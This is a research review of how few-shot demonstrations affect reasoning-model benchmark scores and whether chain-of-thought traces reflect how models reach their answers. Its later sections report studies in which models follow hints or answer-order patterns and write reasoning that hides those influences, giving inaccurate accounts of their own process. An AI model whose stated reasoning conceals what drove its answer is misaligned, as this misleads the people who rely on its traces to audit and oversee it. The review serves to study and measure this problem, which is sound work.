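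Official scores have similar problems. Mistral reported that Mathstral scored 77.1% on GSM8K with demonstrations. Pushkin and colleagues could not reproduce that figure and got at most 74.2% using the dataset's solutions as demonstrations. With only an instruction to think step by step, the model scores 86.1%. Pushkin and colleagues argue that few-shot testing makes such models look weaker than they are, and makes new prompting methods look better by comparing them with a baseline that is too low.

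### Testing without demonstrations

*From Harm to Help* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek tested DeepSeek-R1 without demonstrations because it was concerned that the usual few-shot prompts might hurt the model's performance. It also reports that OpenAI recommends avoiding chain-of-thought prompts in its guide to its reasoning models. It is unclear whether OpenAI's advice covers demonstrations, because telling a model to reason is different from showing it solved examples.

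Practice in 2026 is mixed. Pushkin and colleagues describe few-shot chain of thought as still standard in many official reports, but the reports they cite, for Mathstral and Qwen2.5, are two years old. Some independent testers now run the same model with and without demonstrations. Readers therefore can't tell from a benchmark's name which kind of prompt produced a score.

### Good demonstrations, lower scores

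The old demonstrations may have been too poor for the new models. Wang and colleagues (a different Wang from the two in earlier sections) tested this by giving reasoning models much better ones. Their demonstrations came from OpenThoughts, a set of 114,000 problems with long reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1. For each test question, they retrieved the problems closest in meaning and put one or more of them in the prompt. The test questions came from AIME 2025 and GPQA Diamond, a 198-question subset of GPQA. They tested three Qwen3 models and two smaller models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs.

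Every model did worse on both benchmarks when given demonstrations. One demonstration lowered accuracy by roughly 6 to 16% on AIME and 1 to 5% on GPQA. Three demonstrations lowered it by up to 35% on AIME and by 4 to 8% on GPQA.

AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points. Wang and colleagues averaged five runs, which gives 150 attempts per score. For a model that scores about 42%, the run-to-run noise in the difference between two such scores has a standard error of at most about

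√(2 × 0.42 × 0.58 / 150) ≈ 5.7 points.

If the reported percentages are percentage points, the smallest AIME drops could be due to chance for any one model. The same calculation for GPQA gives about 2.2 points, so the smallest drops there could also be due to chance. But chance is unlikely to explain why all five models' scores fell on both benchmarks, and fell further with more demonstrations.

### Two suggested causes

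Wang and colleagues blame two kinds of error. In *semantic misleading*, the model treats a similar question as the same question and copies steps from the demonstration. In *strategy transfer failure*, the demonstration contains a useful method, but the model doesn't extract it or applies it wrongly.

Their main example of the first kind is weaker than it looks. The AIME problem concerns numbers that use the digits 1 to 8 once each and are divisible by 22. The demonstration used the same digits to make two four-digit numbers as close as possible, and it split the digits into two groups with sums of around 18. The model then concluded that the digits in odd positions and the digits in even positions must each add up to 18. This copied step is correct, although Wang and colleagues present it as a misapplied shortcut. The eight digits add up to 36, so the difference between the two sums is even.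 Divisibility by 11 also makes it a multiple of 11, so it must be 0 or 22. A difference of 22 would need four digits that add up to 29, but the largest four add up to only 26. The model may still have omitted this argument or the requirement that the last digit be even.

The example of the second kind is more convincing. The problem is to count the ways to choose chairs from a row of 16 so that no chosen chair has chosen chairs on both sides. The demonstration listed every pair of neighbours to rule out forbidden pairs. The model should have listed groups of three in the same way, but it ruled out all neighbouring pairs, a much stricter condition that gives the wrong count.

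These are selected cases. Wang and colleagues don't count how often each error occurs, so nobody knows how much of the loss either one explains.

### Taking the demonstrations away again

They also ran a simple test of where the harm happens. The model wrote its reasoning with one demonstration in the prompt. The experimenters then removed the demonstration and had the model answer from the question and its own reasoning. In the notation used earlier, the probability of a trace and answer changes from

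p(z | x, D) · p(y | x, z, D) to p(z | x, D) · p(y | x, z).

Accuracy rose on both benchmarks for the two models tested, but it stayed below the score with no demonstrations. The demonstration therefore seems to interfere with both the reasoning and the final answer.

In their full method, *Insight-to-Solve*, the model compares the demonstration question with the test question and notes which strategies from the demonstration should carry over. It then solves the test question using those notes, without the demonstrated trace. A longer version adds rounds in which the model checks and revises its reasoning. The table compares both versions with majority voting, in which the model answers several times without demonstrations and the most common answer is used.

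| Test and model | One answer | Vote of 3 | Insights | Vote of 32 | Insights and revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, R1-distilled 7B | 42.0 | 46.7 | 48.0 | 52.0 | 51.3 |
| AIME, R1-distilled 14B | 50.0 | 51.3 | 54.0 | 62.0 | 60.0 |
| AIME, Qwen3-1.7B | 36.0 | 39.3 | 41.3 | 44.7 | 42.7 |
| GPQA, R1-distilled 7B | 51.3 | 53.1 | 53.3 | 55.7 | 55.2 |
| GPQA, R1-distilled 14B | 59.5 | 59.5 | 59.6 | 60.3 | 63.0 |
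| GPQA, Qwen3-1.7B | 39.0 | 40.1 | 40.3 | 41.9 | 42.4 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that demonstrations can become an asset, but the extra computation seems to matter more than anything the models learned from them. The insights raised every score, by up to 6 points on AIME. The vote of three, which uses the same number of calls that include the test question, gets most of that gain for two of the three models. The remaining gain is 1.3 to 2.7 points on AIME, which is less than one problem, and at most 0.2 points on GPQA.

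### What this means for gold traces

A model wrote these traces, so they aren't gold, but gold traces would probably have most of the same problems. A demonstration question can misleadingly resemble the test question no matter who wrote its solution. Unfamiliar style can't explain the losses of the two DeepSeek models, because they had trained on traces like these, but a dataset's own solutions would also be in an unfamiliar style. The one clear advantage of gold traces is that they are usually much shorter.

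Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, separate the correctness of a demonstration from its usefulness. A demonstration is correct if its answer is the right one for its question. Its usefulness is

U_i = R(D without i) − R(D),

where R is the error rate on the test questions. If U_i is negative, the model makes fewer mistakes without demonstration i. They edited demonstration questions while keeping every answer correct. In mathematics, for example, they changed "4 marbles" to "4 marbles weighing 50 kg" and left the reasoning and the answer as they were. Such edits could lower accuracy substantially, especially for smaller models and harder tasks. On a test of whether film reviews are positive or negative, some models did worse with the edited examples than with none. A guarantee that a trace is correct is therefore no guarantee that it will raise the score,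 let alone inflate it.

### Do demonstrations hurt reasoning models?

Chung and colleagues seem to have found the opposite, since the reasoning models they tested generally improved as the number of dataset demonstrations grew from 16 to 128. On DetectiveQA, GPT-5.2's score rose steadily from 80.5% to 85.7%.

The two results have different baselines, so they conflict less than they appear to. Wang and colleagues compare one to three demonstrations with none. Chung and colleagues compare 128 with 16, and their tables have no zero-shot scores. If the first few demonstrations lower a model's score by 15 points and the next hundred raise it by 7, both findings are true.

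With 16 demonstrations, Qwen3-8B scored 57.6% on MATH geometry problems. The same model scored 95.2% on MATH-500, which covers all subjects, when Lee and colleagues tested it before training it. Geometry may be harder than average, but the gap suggests that something in the set-up lowered the geometry score. The cause could have been the demonstrations or the scoring. Chung and colleagues required an exact match with the reference answer, so a right answer in another form would fail. If the scoring was the cause, more demonstrations would help by showing the expected form. That would explain why Qwen3-8B improved nearly as much when every demonstration contained the same useless trace, since it could still imitate the answers.

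Apart from the baselines, the studies differ in three ways that could matter.

Accuracy fell as the number of demonstrations rose from one to three, but usually improved as it rose from 16 to 128. The number of demonstrations alone could explain these opposite trends only if accuracy falls and then recovers, and neither study tested numbers between three and 16.

Wang and colleagues always retrieved the problems most similar to the test problem. Chung and colleagues usually didn't, and when they did, similar demonstrations led to worse results on reasoning tasks than dissimilar ones, including when reasoning models were considered separately. This fits the diagnosis of semantic misleading. But Wang and colleagues had no control with randomly chosen demonstrations, so it isn't clear how much of the loss they found comes from similarity.

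Some of the larger losses with three demonstrations could come from models running out of room in the context. The R1 traces for AIME averaged 6,142 tokens, and the longest had 13,813. Chung and colleagues fitted 128 demonstrations into at most 131,000 tokens, so theirs averaged about 1,000 tokens or fewer. Wang and colleagues limited the context to 32,000 tokens. Three average demonstrations with their answers take up more than 20,000 of those, which leaves around 11,000 for the model's own reasoning if the limit covers both. Reasoning models often need more than that on AIME. A single demonstration leaves far more space, so this is a weaker explanation for the drops of 6 to 16%.

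Similarity and length probably both contribute, and without a zero-shot baseline, there may be no real conflict left to explain. Testing this would require varying all three on one model, starting from zero demonstrations.

A limit on output length can also reverse the measured effect of demonstrations. Manik and Wang (2026), in *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models*, tested seven open models on 238 GSM8K questions. Qwen3-8B did best with demonstrations, at 81.9%, the highest score of any model. Gemma 4 26B fell from 79.4% without demonstrations to 68.1% with them, a difference of about 2.8 standard errors. But they cut off every GSM8K answer at 512 tokens, and a reasoning model can easily reach that limit before it reaches a conclusion. Short demonstrations may have helped Qwen3-8B mainly by making it finish within the limit. In Ye and colleagues' tests,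 Qwen3-8B did 3.5 points worse with gold demonstrations than with none. Under every prompt, Phi-4-Reasoning gave no readable answer to at least 95.8% of the GSM8K questions, so its scores barely measure its arithmetic.

### How large an effect has to be

Demonstrations are one of many settings that affect a benchmark score. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks with ten models in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), checking every stage from the questions to the averaging of results. On one task, identifying the attack techniques in a text, they tried zero-shot, four-example and chain-of-thought prompts. The median gap between a model's best and worst scores was 7 points, and the largest was 40.

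That gap is partly an artefact of the scoring program, which reads only the last line of the output. Correct techniques named in the reasoning earn no credit if that line omits them. The 7-point gap was also measured with three kinds of prompt on a single task, so it does not estimate the general effect of demonstrations.

Other settings did more damage:

- One benchmark stopped the output at the first line break, which cut off Qwen3.6 before it had answered. It scored 0.0%, and 85.9% once they removed the stop and let it finish.
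- A cybersecurity model called Primus-Merged scored either 0.3% or 80.0% on identical outputs. The lower score required the whole output to match the answer, and the higher one accepted a right answer at the start.
- One program left unreadable answers out of the total. Gemma 4 gave two readable answers to 1,000 questions, both correct, and scored 100%.

These are extreme cases, and typical effects were smaller. For example, the choice of extraction rule changed the median affected model's score by only 1.3 points. The audit covers only cybersecurity, where answers often have to follow strict formats.

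This matters less for demonstrations when the same tester produces both scores and changes only the traces, because most faults then affect both scores equally. The exception is a fault that the demonstrations can hide or expose, such as the rule that gave Qwen a score of 3.0%. Otherwise, the difference between the scores has to exceed only the sampling error and the effect of drawing other demonstrations. On GSM8K, two standard errors are about 3 points.

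A gap of less than about 7 points between scores from two different reports is poor evidence about the effect of demonstrations, because the type of prompt alone moved the typical model's score that far in the audit. Most gaps between gold and self-generated traces are under 5 points. Gaps that small can be meaningful within one experiment, but a reader couldn't detect them by comparing a gold-prompted score from one laboratory with a zero-shot score from another.

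*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks in which 29 were highly saturated, with the leading models' scores close together. On such a benchmark, even a 2-point effect from demonstrations could change which model ranks first, though it would be very little evidence of which one reasons better.

### What testers should disclose

Berriche and colleagues examined 72 settings and found that 44 lacked enough documentation to be reproduced. They want benchmark makers to publish the exact prompt, the generation settings and a working copy of the extraction program. Benchmark makers should also, in their view, state how they handle unreadable answers and report how many there were.

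Testers reporting few-shot scores should also say who wrote each reasoning trace and whether that person or model could see the answer at the time. They should say where the demonstration questions came from and whether the set was fixed, random or chosen to match each test question. They should also report the order of the demonstrations, since it can change a score by several points.

The position of the correct answer can also affect scores. Manik and Wang found that their prepared copy of TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test about common misconceptions, had the correct answer in position A for all 500 questions. A model that always chose A would have scored 100%. They shuffled the options, which lowered that strategy's score to 23.8%, and balanced the answer positions in the demonstrations.

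The most useful addition would be a zero-shot score from the same pipeline, with the same extraction rule and a length limit that lets the model finish. Without that score, a reader can't tell whether the demonstrations raised or lowered the result. Testers should also report how many runs they did, how many different sets of demonstrations they drew, and how many outputs hit the length limit. If they keep the raw outputs, anyone can apply another extraction rule without running the model again.

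## Whether the written reasoning reflects how the answer was reached

A tester who reports all of this may still not know whether the model reached its answers through the steps it wrote. Many readers take a chain-of-thought score as evidence of reasoning, which assumes that the written steps produced the answers. If the model got its answers some other way, the score is still an accurate count of right answers, but it is weaker evidence of reasoning.

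### Faithful, correct and plausible

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a trace as faithful if it identifies every factor that was important in causing the answer and correctly describes how those factors led to it. The trace doesn't have to mention every internal calculation. Each step should matter to the answer, the answer should depend on the steps, and no important cause should be left out. Barez and colleagues also want the steps to be logically sound, but they admit that this isn't strictly necessary, because a model can itself reason badly. Leaving soundness out of the definition keeps faithfulness separate from correctness.

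A trace can be correct but unfaithful, meaning that it misdescribes how the model reached its answer. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment by Lindsey and colleagues, who traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model relied partly on something like a lookup table for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When the experimenters asked how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding digits and carrying the one. If a model did add digit by digit, but forgot the carry and wrote 85, its trace would be faithful despite the error.

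*Plausibility*, or how convincing a trace is to a reader, is another separate property. In another of Lindsey and colleagues' cases, the prompt gave a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a multi-step derivation that ended in 4, but its internal activity showed that it had worked backwards from the hint. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) describes the opposite mismatch. A model was asked to name the culture once known as the temple-mound builders. It wrote that "Mississippian" seemed to fit best, then chose "Hohokam", giving as its reason that the prompt said a Stanford professor had chosen it. This is a poor reason, but it seems to be what changed the answer.

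### What models take from demonstrations

Ye and Durrett (2022), in *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, gave models demonstrations with gold explanations and checked the explanations the models wrote. Their simplest task uses short generated stories. For example, Danielle is a student and Mary hangs out with Danielle, so the answer to "Who hangs out with a student?" is Mary. The gold explanation consists of those two facts. Each prompt had 16 demonstrations, with the explanation either before or after the answer.

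When the explanation came before the answer, accuracy rose from 72.0% to 86.9% for text-davinci-002 and from 54.8% to 58.5% for the older text-davinci-001. It fell from 40.5% to 29.6% for OPT, an open model with 175 billion parameters. A program then checked whether each explanation matched the story and whether the answer followed from the explanation. The table shows the results for one set of demonstrations.

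| Model and order | Right answer | Explanation matches the story | Answer follows from the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-001, explanation first | 58.4% | 72.8% | 64.8% |
| text-davinci-001, answer first | 54.8% | 51.6% | 95.2% |
| text-davinci-002, explanation first | 86.0% | 91.6% | 85.2% |
| text-davinci-002, answer first | 81.6% | 83.2% | 96.4% |

When text-davinci-001 explained before answering, more than a third of its answers did not follow from the explanation, so those explanations can't fully account for how it reached the answers. When it answered first, the explanation nearly always supported the answer but was true only about half the time.

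The models learned the sentence pattern of the gold demonstrations and used it in every explanation, but the content was often wrong. Ye and Durrett tested only gold explanations, so the experiment can't show whether they were better or worse in this respect than explanations from other sources.

An explanation that comes after the answer can't have caused it, but it can still help predict whether the answer is right. Ye and Durrett went through text-davinci-001's five most likely answers in order and took the first one whose explanation matched the story. This raised accuracy from 52.4% to 74.8%.

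Demonstrations can also affect answers in ways that don't appear in the traces. Turpin and colleagues (2023) reordered the options in multiple-choice demonstrations so that the right answer was always (A). According to Barez and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed such a pattern even to a wrong answer, and wrote detailed reasoning supporting it. Their traces never mentioned the pattern. Barez and colleagues say that accuracy fell by as much as 36%, but Turpin and colleagues also tried other cues, so the largest fall may not be due to the reordering. In Nowak and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-8B didn't mention the pattern either, but there the pattern raised the score.

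Chua and Evans used a different pattern in their demonstrations, marking each correct option with a black square. In the test question, they put the square next to an option that might be wrong. They looked only at questions where the square changed the model's answer. DeepSeek-R1 mentioned the square's influence in 25% of these cases, a Gemini reasoning model in 35% and a Qwen one in 17%. The best model without reasoning training, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did so in 3%. In another test, one demonstration gave the wrong answer to the test question itself. When this changed the answer, the Gemini reasoning model mentioned the demonstration's influence 49% of the time, while no model without reasoning training did so more than 2% of the time.

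### Cutting the trace short and adding mistakes

Lanham, Chen and colleagues introduced the best-known tests in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). They asked a model with 175 billion parameters to think step by step on eight multiple-choice tasks, and sampled 100 reasoning traces per question. They then cut each trace at every sentence boundary, including before the first sentence, and asked for a final answer each time. If the model gives the same answer wherever the cut falls, the steps after the cut did not affect the answer.

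Let m(f) be the share of answers that match the full-trace answer when the model sees only the first fraction f of the trace. The score is the area over that curve,

AOC = ∫₀¹ [1 − m(f)] df,

so 0 means that cutting the trace never changed the answer. Lanham and colleagues average this over traces of different lengths.

In a second test, another model rewrites one sentence of the trace to include a mistake, and the original model continues from there to an answer. In one question, 30% of a population own a television, and 24% of those own at least four. The original trace multiplied the two percentages and correctly chose 7.2%. With 24% changed to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which was not an option, and chose 4.67%. Lanham and colleagues say that the model often picks the nearest option in such cases, but 7.2% is slightly nearer. The table shows the results for five of the tasks.

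| Task | AOC, trace cut short | AOC, mistake added | Accuracy without trace | Accuracy with trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

On ARC Easy, the model could already produce nearly all the answers without the traces, so the traces hardly affected them. On AQuA, its answers depended much more on the traces. On LogiQA, the traces often changed the answer but raised accuracy by only about a point.

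A low AOC doesn't prove that a trace is unfaithful. A model can reach its answer early and still write down the calculation that produced it. Lee and colleagues' answer-first rate detects early answers only when they appear in the text. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent way to observe the model's internal reasoning.

Two other tests checked whether the trace helped in ways its stated reasoning doesn't show. Replacing the trace with rows of dots did not raise accuracy, so the extra text alone gave no benefit. Rewording the trace barely changed accuracy, so the model was probably not storing information in its choice of words.

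Larger models can look less faithful because they depend less on the trace. On seven of the eight tasks, Lanham and colleagues found that a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often after reasoning than the 175-billion-parameter one did. This comparison can also make models that guess look faithful, since their answers may change at random. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) lists six small Pythia models that score 17% to 26% on AQuA, close to the 20% expected from guessing among five options. Their unfaithfulness scores are also low, at 16% to 24%, but models that can barely answer the questions are not good examples of faithful reasoning.

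### Planting hints

Experimenters can test whether a trace reports a known influence by asking a question normally, then again with a hint that points to another answer. They keep only the cases where the model switches to the hinted answer, and check whether its trace acknowledges the hint. Chen, Benton and colleagues did this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) with six kinds of hint on MMLU and GPQA. Young's *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that influenced it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Traces that omitted the hint were longer than those that acknowledged it, so a trace's length doesn't indicate that it is complete.

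Young repeated the test on 12 open reasoning models, some released in late 2025 or early 2026. Across 498 questions, he found 10,276 cases in which a hint changed the answer. The rate at which models acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training mattered more than its size. Models were least likely to mention hints that appealed to consistency, doing so 35.5% of the time.

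These rates depend heavily on the details of the test. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 39% across Chen and colleagues' hints, but Chua and Evans got 59% when the hint was a Stanford professor's endorsement of an answer and 25% when it used black squares. They also found that models change 1% to 5% of their answers for unrelated reasons. A hint usually changed 10% to 30% of answers, so some of those changes may have had nothing to do with the hint, and in those cases a faithful trace need not mention it. The rates also depend on how the traces are classified. Young reports that three methods gave rates up to 12.9 points apart on the same cases.

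It also matters which text the tester reads, because someone who saw only the final answers would miss most of the models' acknowledgements of the hint. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' private reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. Young concludes that models suppress the acknowledgement, but they may just be leaving it out of a short answer, as they leave out most of their reasoning.

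### Contradictory answers to natural questions

Hints are artificial, so Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for contradictions between models' answers to questions without hints. They wrote 4,834 pairs of questions such as "Is X south of Y?" and "Is Y south of X?", and removed ambiguous pairs. One answer in each pair should be yes and the other no. Each model answered every question ten times.

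A pair of questions counted as unfaithful only if it met three conditions. The model's accuracy on the two questions had to differ by at least 50 percentage points. The model also had to lean towards yes or no by at least 5 points across similar questions, and the correct answer to the question it got wrong more often had to go against that tendency. These conditions exclude most one-off mistakes.

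In one case, Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It correctly reasoned from their hemispheres and answered no in 198 of 200 attempts. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it wrongly answered no in 126 of 200 attempts. One of those 126 traces included the argument that "south of" means little for places on different continents, an objection that did not appear when the correct answer was no.

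GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate of unfaithful pairs, at 13.5%. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 0.37%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was 0.04% (two pairs) with a small reasoning budget. These figures count only strong, repeated contradictions of one kind, so they don't show how often traces are unfaithful in general. Some of the contradictions may instead occur because a change of wording makes a model recall different facts. One reason Arcuschin and colleagues consider this less likely is that they could partially detect the bias inside the model before it began to reason.

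Accuracy did not reliably predict these rates. Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended reasoning and the earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet had similar accuracy on the questions, but rates of 1.84% and 0.45%. On hard maths problems, models sometimes reached the right answer through a step that the same model classified as illogical when asked about it separately.

### Copying the last number

A model that ignores most of its trace may still take the answer from the last line. Liu (2026), in *The Readout Shortcut*, tested this on GSM8K with three small models. For problems each model had solved, Liu altered the numbers in its trace and had the model finish from there. The table shows how often each model gave the right answer. The rows use slightly different sets of problems.

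| What the trace contained | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right steps and right answer | 100% | 99.6% | 60.4% |
| Wrong numbers in the steps, right answer | 100% | 99.1% | 58.0% |
| Right steps, wrong answer | 7.6% | 8.4% | 1.0% |
| Right steps, cut off before the answer | 39.9% | 18.3% | 5.8% |
| No trace | 10.6% | 1.9% | 1.4% |

Wrong numbers in the steps made almost no difference if the trace still contained the right answer. Qwen could finish many of the problems when the trace stopped before the answer, but it rarely corrected a wrong answer at the end. When Liu added a new wrong number after the correct answer, Qwen and Llama copied it 87% to 95% of the time. Gemma copied it 12% to 19% of the time, and models with 7 to 8 billion parameters also copied it less often.

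Liu's experiment doesn't show that the steps were useless when the models first wrote them, because it concerns p(y | x, z, D), the step from a finished trace to an answer. The model may have needed the earlier steps to write the last number in the trace, in which case copying that number as the answer is sensible.

The result makes Lanham and colleagues' tests harder to interpret. Cutting a trace short removes its last number, so the answer can change even if the model would not have used any earlier step. A high AOC could therefore partly reflect copying of that number. Their model was much larger and chose from listed options, so it is unknown how much copying affected their results.

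### Do the tests understate faithfulness?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint tests count incomplete traces as unfaithful. A short trace can't include everything that affected an answer, and leaving out the hint doesn't make the rest false. On three small models, their own hint test classed at least 80% of traces as unfaithful. They then replaced those traces with three dots. In many settings, this changed the answer in more than 20% of cases, and in one setting in 60%, so some of these traces did affect the answer.

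They also measured how often at least one of several traces mentions the hint. If c of n sampled traces mention it, the chance of finding a mention among k of them is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For Gemma 3 4B, this reached almost 90% with 16 traces when the hint was a professor's opinion. Zaman and Srivastava take the rise as a sign that the traces were incomplete, but it is weak evidence. If each trace had an independent 10% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance of at least one mention in 16 would already be 81%. A reader usually sees one trace.

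When the demonstrations contained black squares, the small models almost never mentioned them, even across many traces. The larger reasoning model Qwen3-32B mentioned them more often as the number of traces grew.

Zaman and Srivastava's strongest argument comes from separating two routes by which a hint can act. Let h be the hinted answer, x the original question, x′ the question with the hint, and z and z′ the traces written without and with it. Averaged over questions, the effects are

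direct = p(h | x′, z) − p(h | x, z),

indirect = p(h | x, z′) − p(h | x, z).

A hint's direct effect is how much it changes the answer when the trace stays the same, and its indirect effect is how much the changed trace alters the answer when the hint is removed. With black squares as the hint, the indirect effect was usually larger, so the squares acted mainly by changing what the model wrote, even though the trace never mentioned them.

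But an indirect effect can appear because z′ states the hinted answer and the model copies it, as Liu's models did. The effect shows that the trace influenced the answer, but not that the stated reasons did.

The language model that Zaman and Srivastava used to decide whether traces mentioned the hint was also unreliable. Only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. They repeated the dot test and one other test, both on only the traces that contained none of the hint's words, and their conclusions held.

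The tests may disagree because they measure different things. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that unfaithful traces were more common when a model's initial belief about the answer was weak, while reasoning left the answer unchanged mostly when that belief was strong. A test based on unchanged answers would therefore flag different questions from one based on unfaithful traces.

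Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, but argue that any notable amount of it is dangerous in fields such as medicine. On a benchmark, an incomplete trace may still show real reasoning, but if it leaves out a pattern in the demonstrations, the reader can't tell that the pattern helped raise the score.

### Traces that predict other answers

Another approach tests whether a trace helps someone predict what the model will do next. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, train models to write such traces. The model answers a question with a hint. A second model reads the trace and predicts the first model's answer to the same question without the hint. If the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its trace to state the hint's influence, and training favours the new version over the old one.

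They scored the predictions on hinted questions as

√(share of influenced answers detected × share of uninfluenced answers recognised).

Training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b raised this score by about 35 points. On ordinary related questions, prediction accuracy improved by only about 2 points, and the training didn't carry over to hints that argued against an option. A trained model can keep following hints as long as it admits doing so, so its traces can become more faithful while its benchmark score stays the same. Training can also reduce the bias itself. In *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (2024), training against one misleading cue reduced biased reasoning on eight others.

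Prediction is an imperfect measure of faithfulness, because a trace can also help by giving facts about the question. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, tested three models on questions about short passages. Step-by-step traces improved predictions of a model's other answers by 18 to 24 points, while explanations written after the answer improved them by 3 to 4. Llama 3 8B's traces improved predictions of its own answers by 24 points, but they also improved predictions of other models' answers by an average of 18, so most of the benefit was not specific to how Llama reached its answers.

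### How unfaithful traces affect a score

Unfaithful reasoning doesn't change final-answer accuracy by itself, but it weakens the conclusions readers can draw from that accuracy. In Freiesleben and Zezulka's terms, faithfulness is one of the extra assumptions needed to get from a score to a claim about reasoning.

*FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a rough idea of how much this could matter. Two annotators read 1,183 traces from four models on questions about logic, facts, maths and biology.

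| | Trace judged faithful | Trace judged unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 605 | 185 |
| Wrong answer | 189 | 204 |

The models answered 67% of the questions correctly. If only correct answers with faithful traces counted, the score would be 51%. The study didn't vary the demonstrations, so the 16-point difference doesn't estimate how much they inflate scores. The annotators judged faithfulness from the text alone, and the most common fault they found was a skipped step. A model could use a step without writing it down, so some of the 185 traces may be faithful but incomplete.

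Demonstrations are more likely to inflate scores that are based on the steps, because they teach a model what good steps look like. There is direct evidence for parts of this argument. Ye and Durrett's models copied the demonstrated form perfectly but often got the facts wrong, and PrOntoQA's proof accuracy depends on sentences that its program can parse. When Chua and Evans had GPT-4o rate pairs of traces on how well they followed instructions, it strongly preferred those that hid a hint's influence to those that admitted it. A grader that checks each step for validity might choose differently.

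Gold demonstrations may raise step-graded scores without making the answers depend more on the steps, though this is an inference. The risk should be greatest when the grader is a language model that responds to style. Ye and Durrett's results show that a program that checks the content is harder to satisfy with form alone. Even a sound step may not be one the model used. For example, Ye and colleagues' ECI2D filter tests whether the steps also solve similar questions, which is evidence of a good method but doesn't show that the model followed it.

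No study seems to have compared the faithfulness of traces written after gold and self-generated demonstrations. Ley, Tanneru and colleagues (2024) came closest in *On the Hardness of Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models*, but they used only self-generated demonstrations. They had models write traces for training questions, scored their faithfulness with a version of Lanham and colleagues' cutting test, and used either the most faithful traces or random ones as demonstrations. Choosing the most faithful traces brought only marginal improvements, which did not hold across datasets.

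Changing the instructions doesn't seem to help much either. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) had DeepSeek-V3.2 judge whether film reviews were positive and explain why each step of its reasoning was necessary. The model wrote more steps, but their measured necessity rose only from 14.1% to 15.4%. Another prompt raised it from 11.9% to 20.6% but lowered accuracy from 95% to 76%. Each test used only 100 reviews.

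The missing comparison would need the same questions in both sets of demonstrations, with correct traces in each. A tester could measure trace accuracy and repeat the cutting and mistake tests on the model's outputs. If gold demonstrations raised trace accuracy but the answers didn't depend more on the steps, the higher score would reflect better-looking reasoning. The tester could also plant the same pattern in both sets to see whether either source makes a model more likely to mention it.
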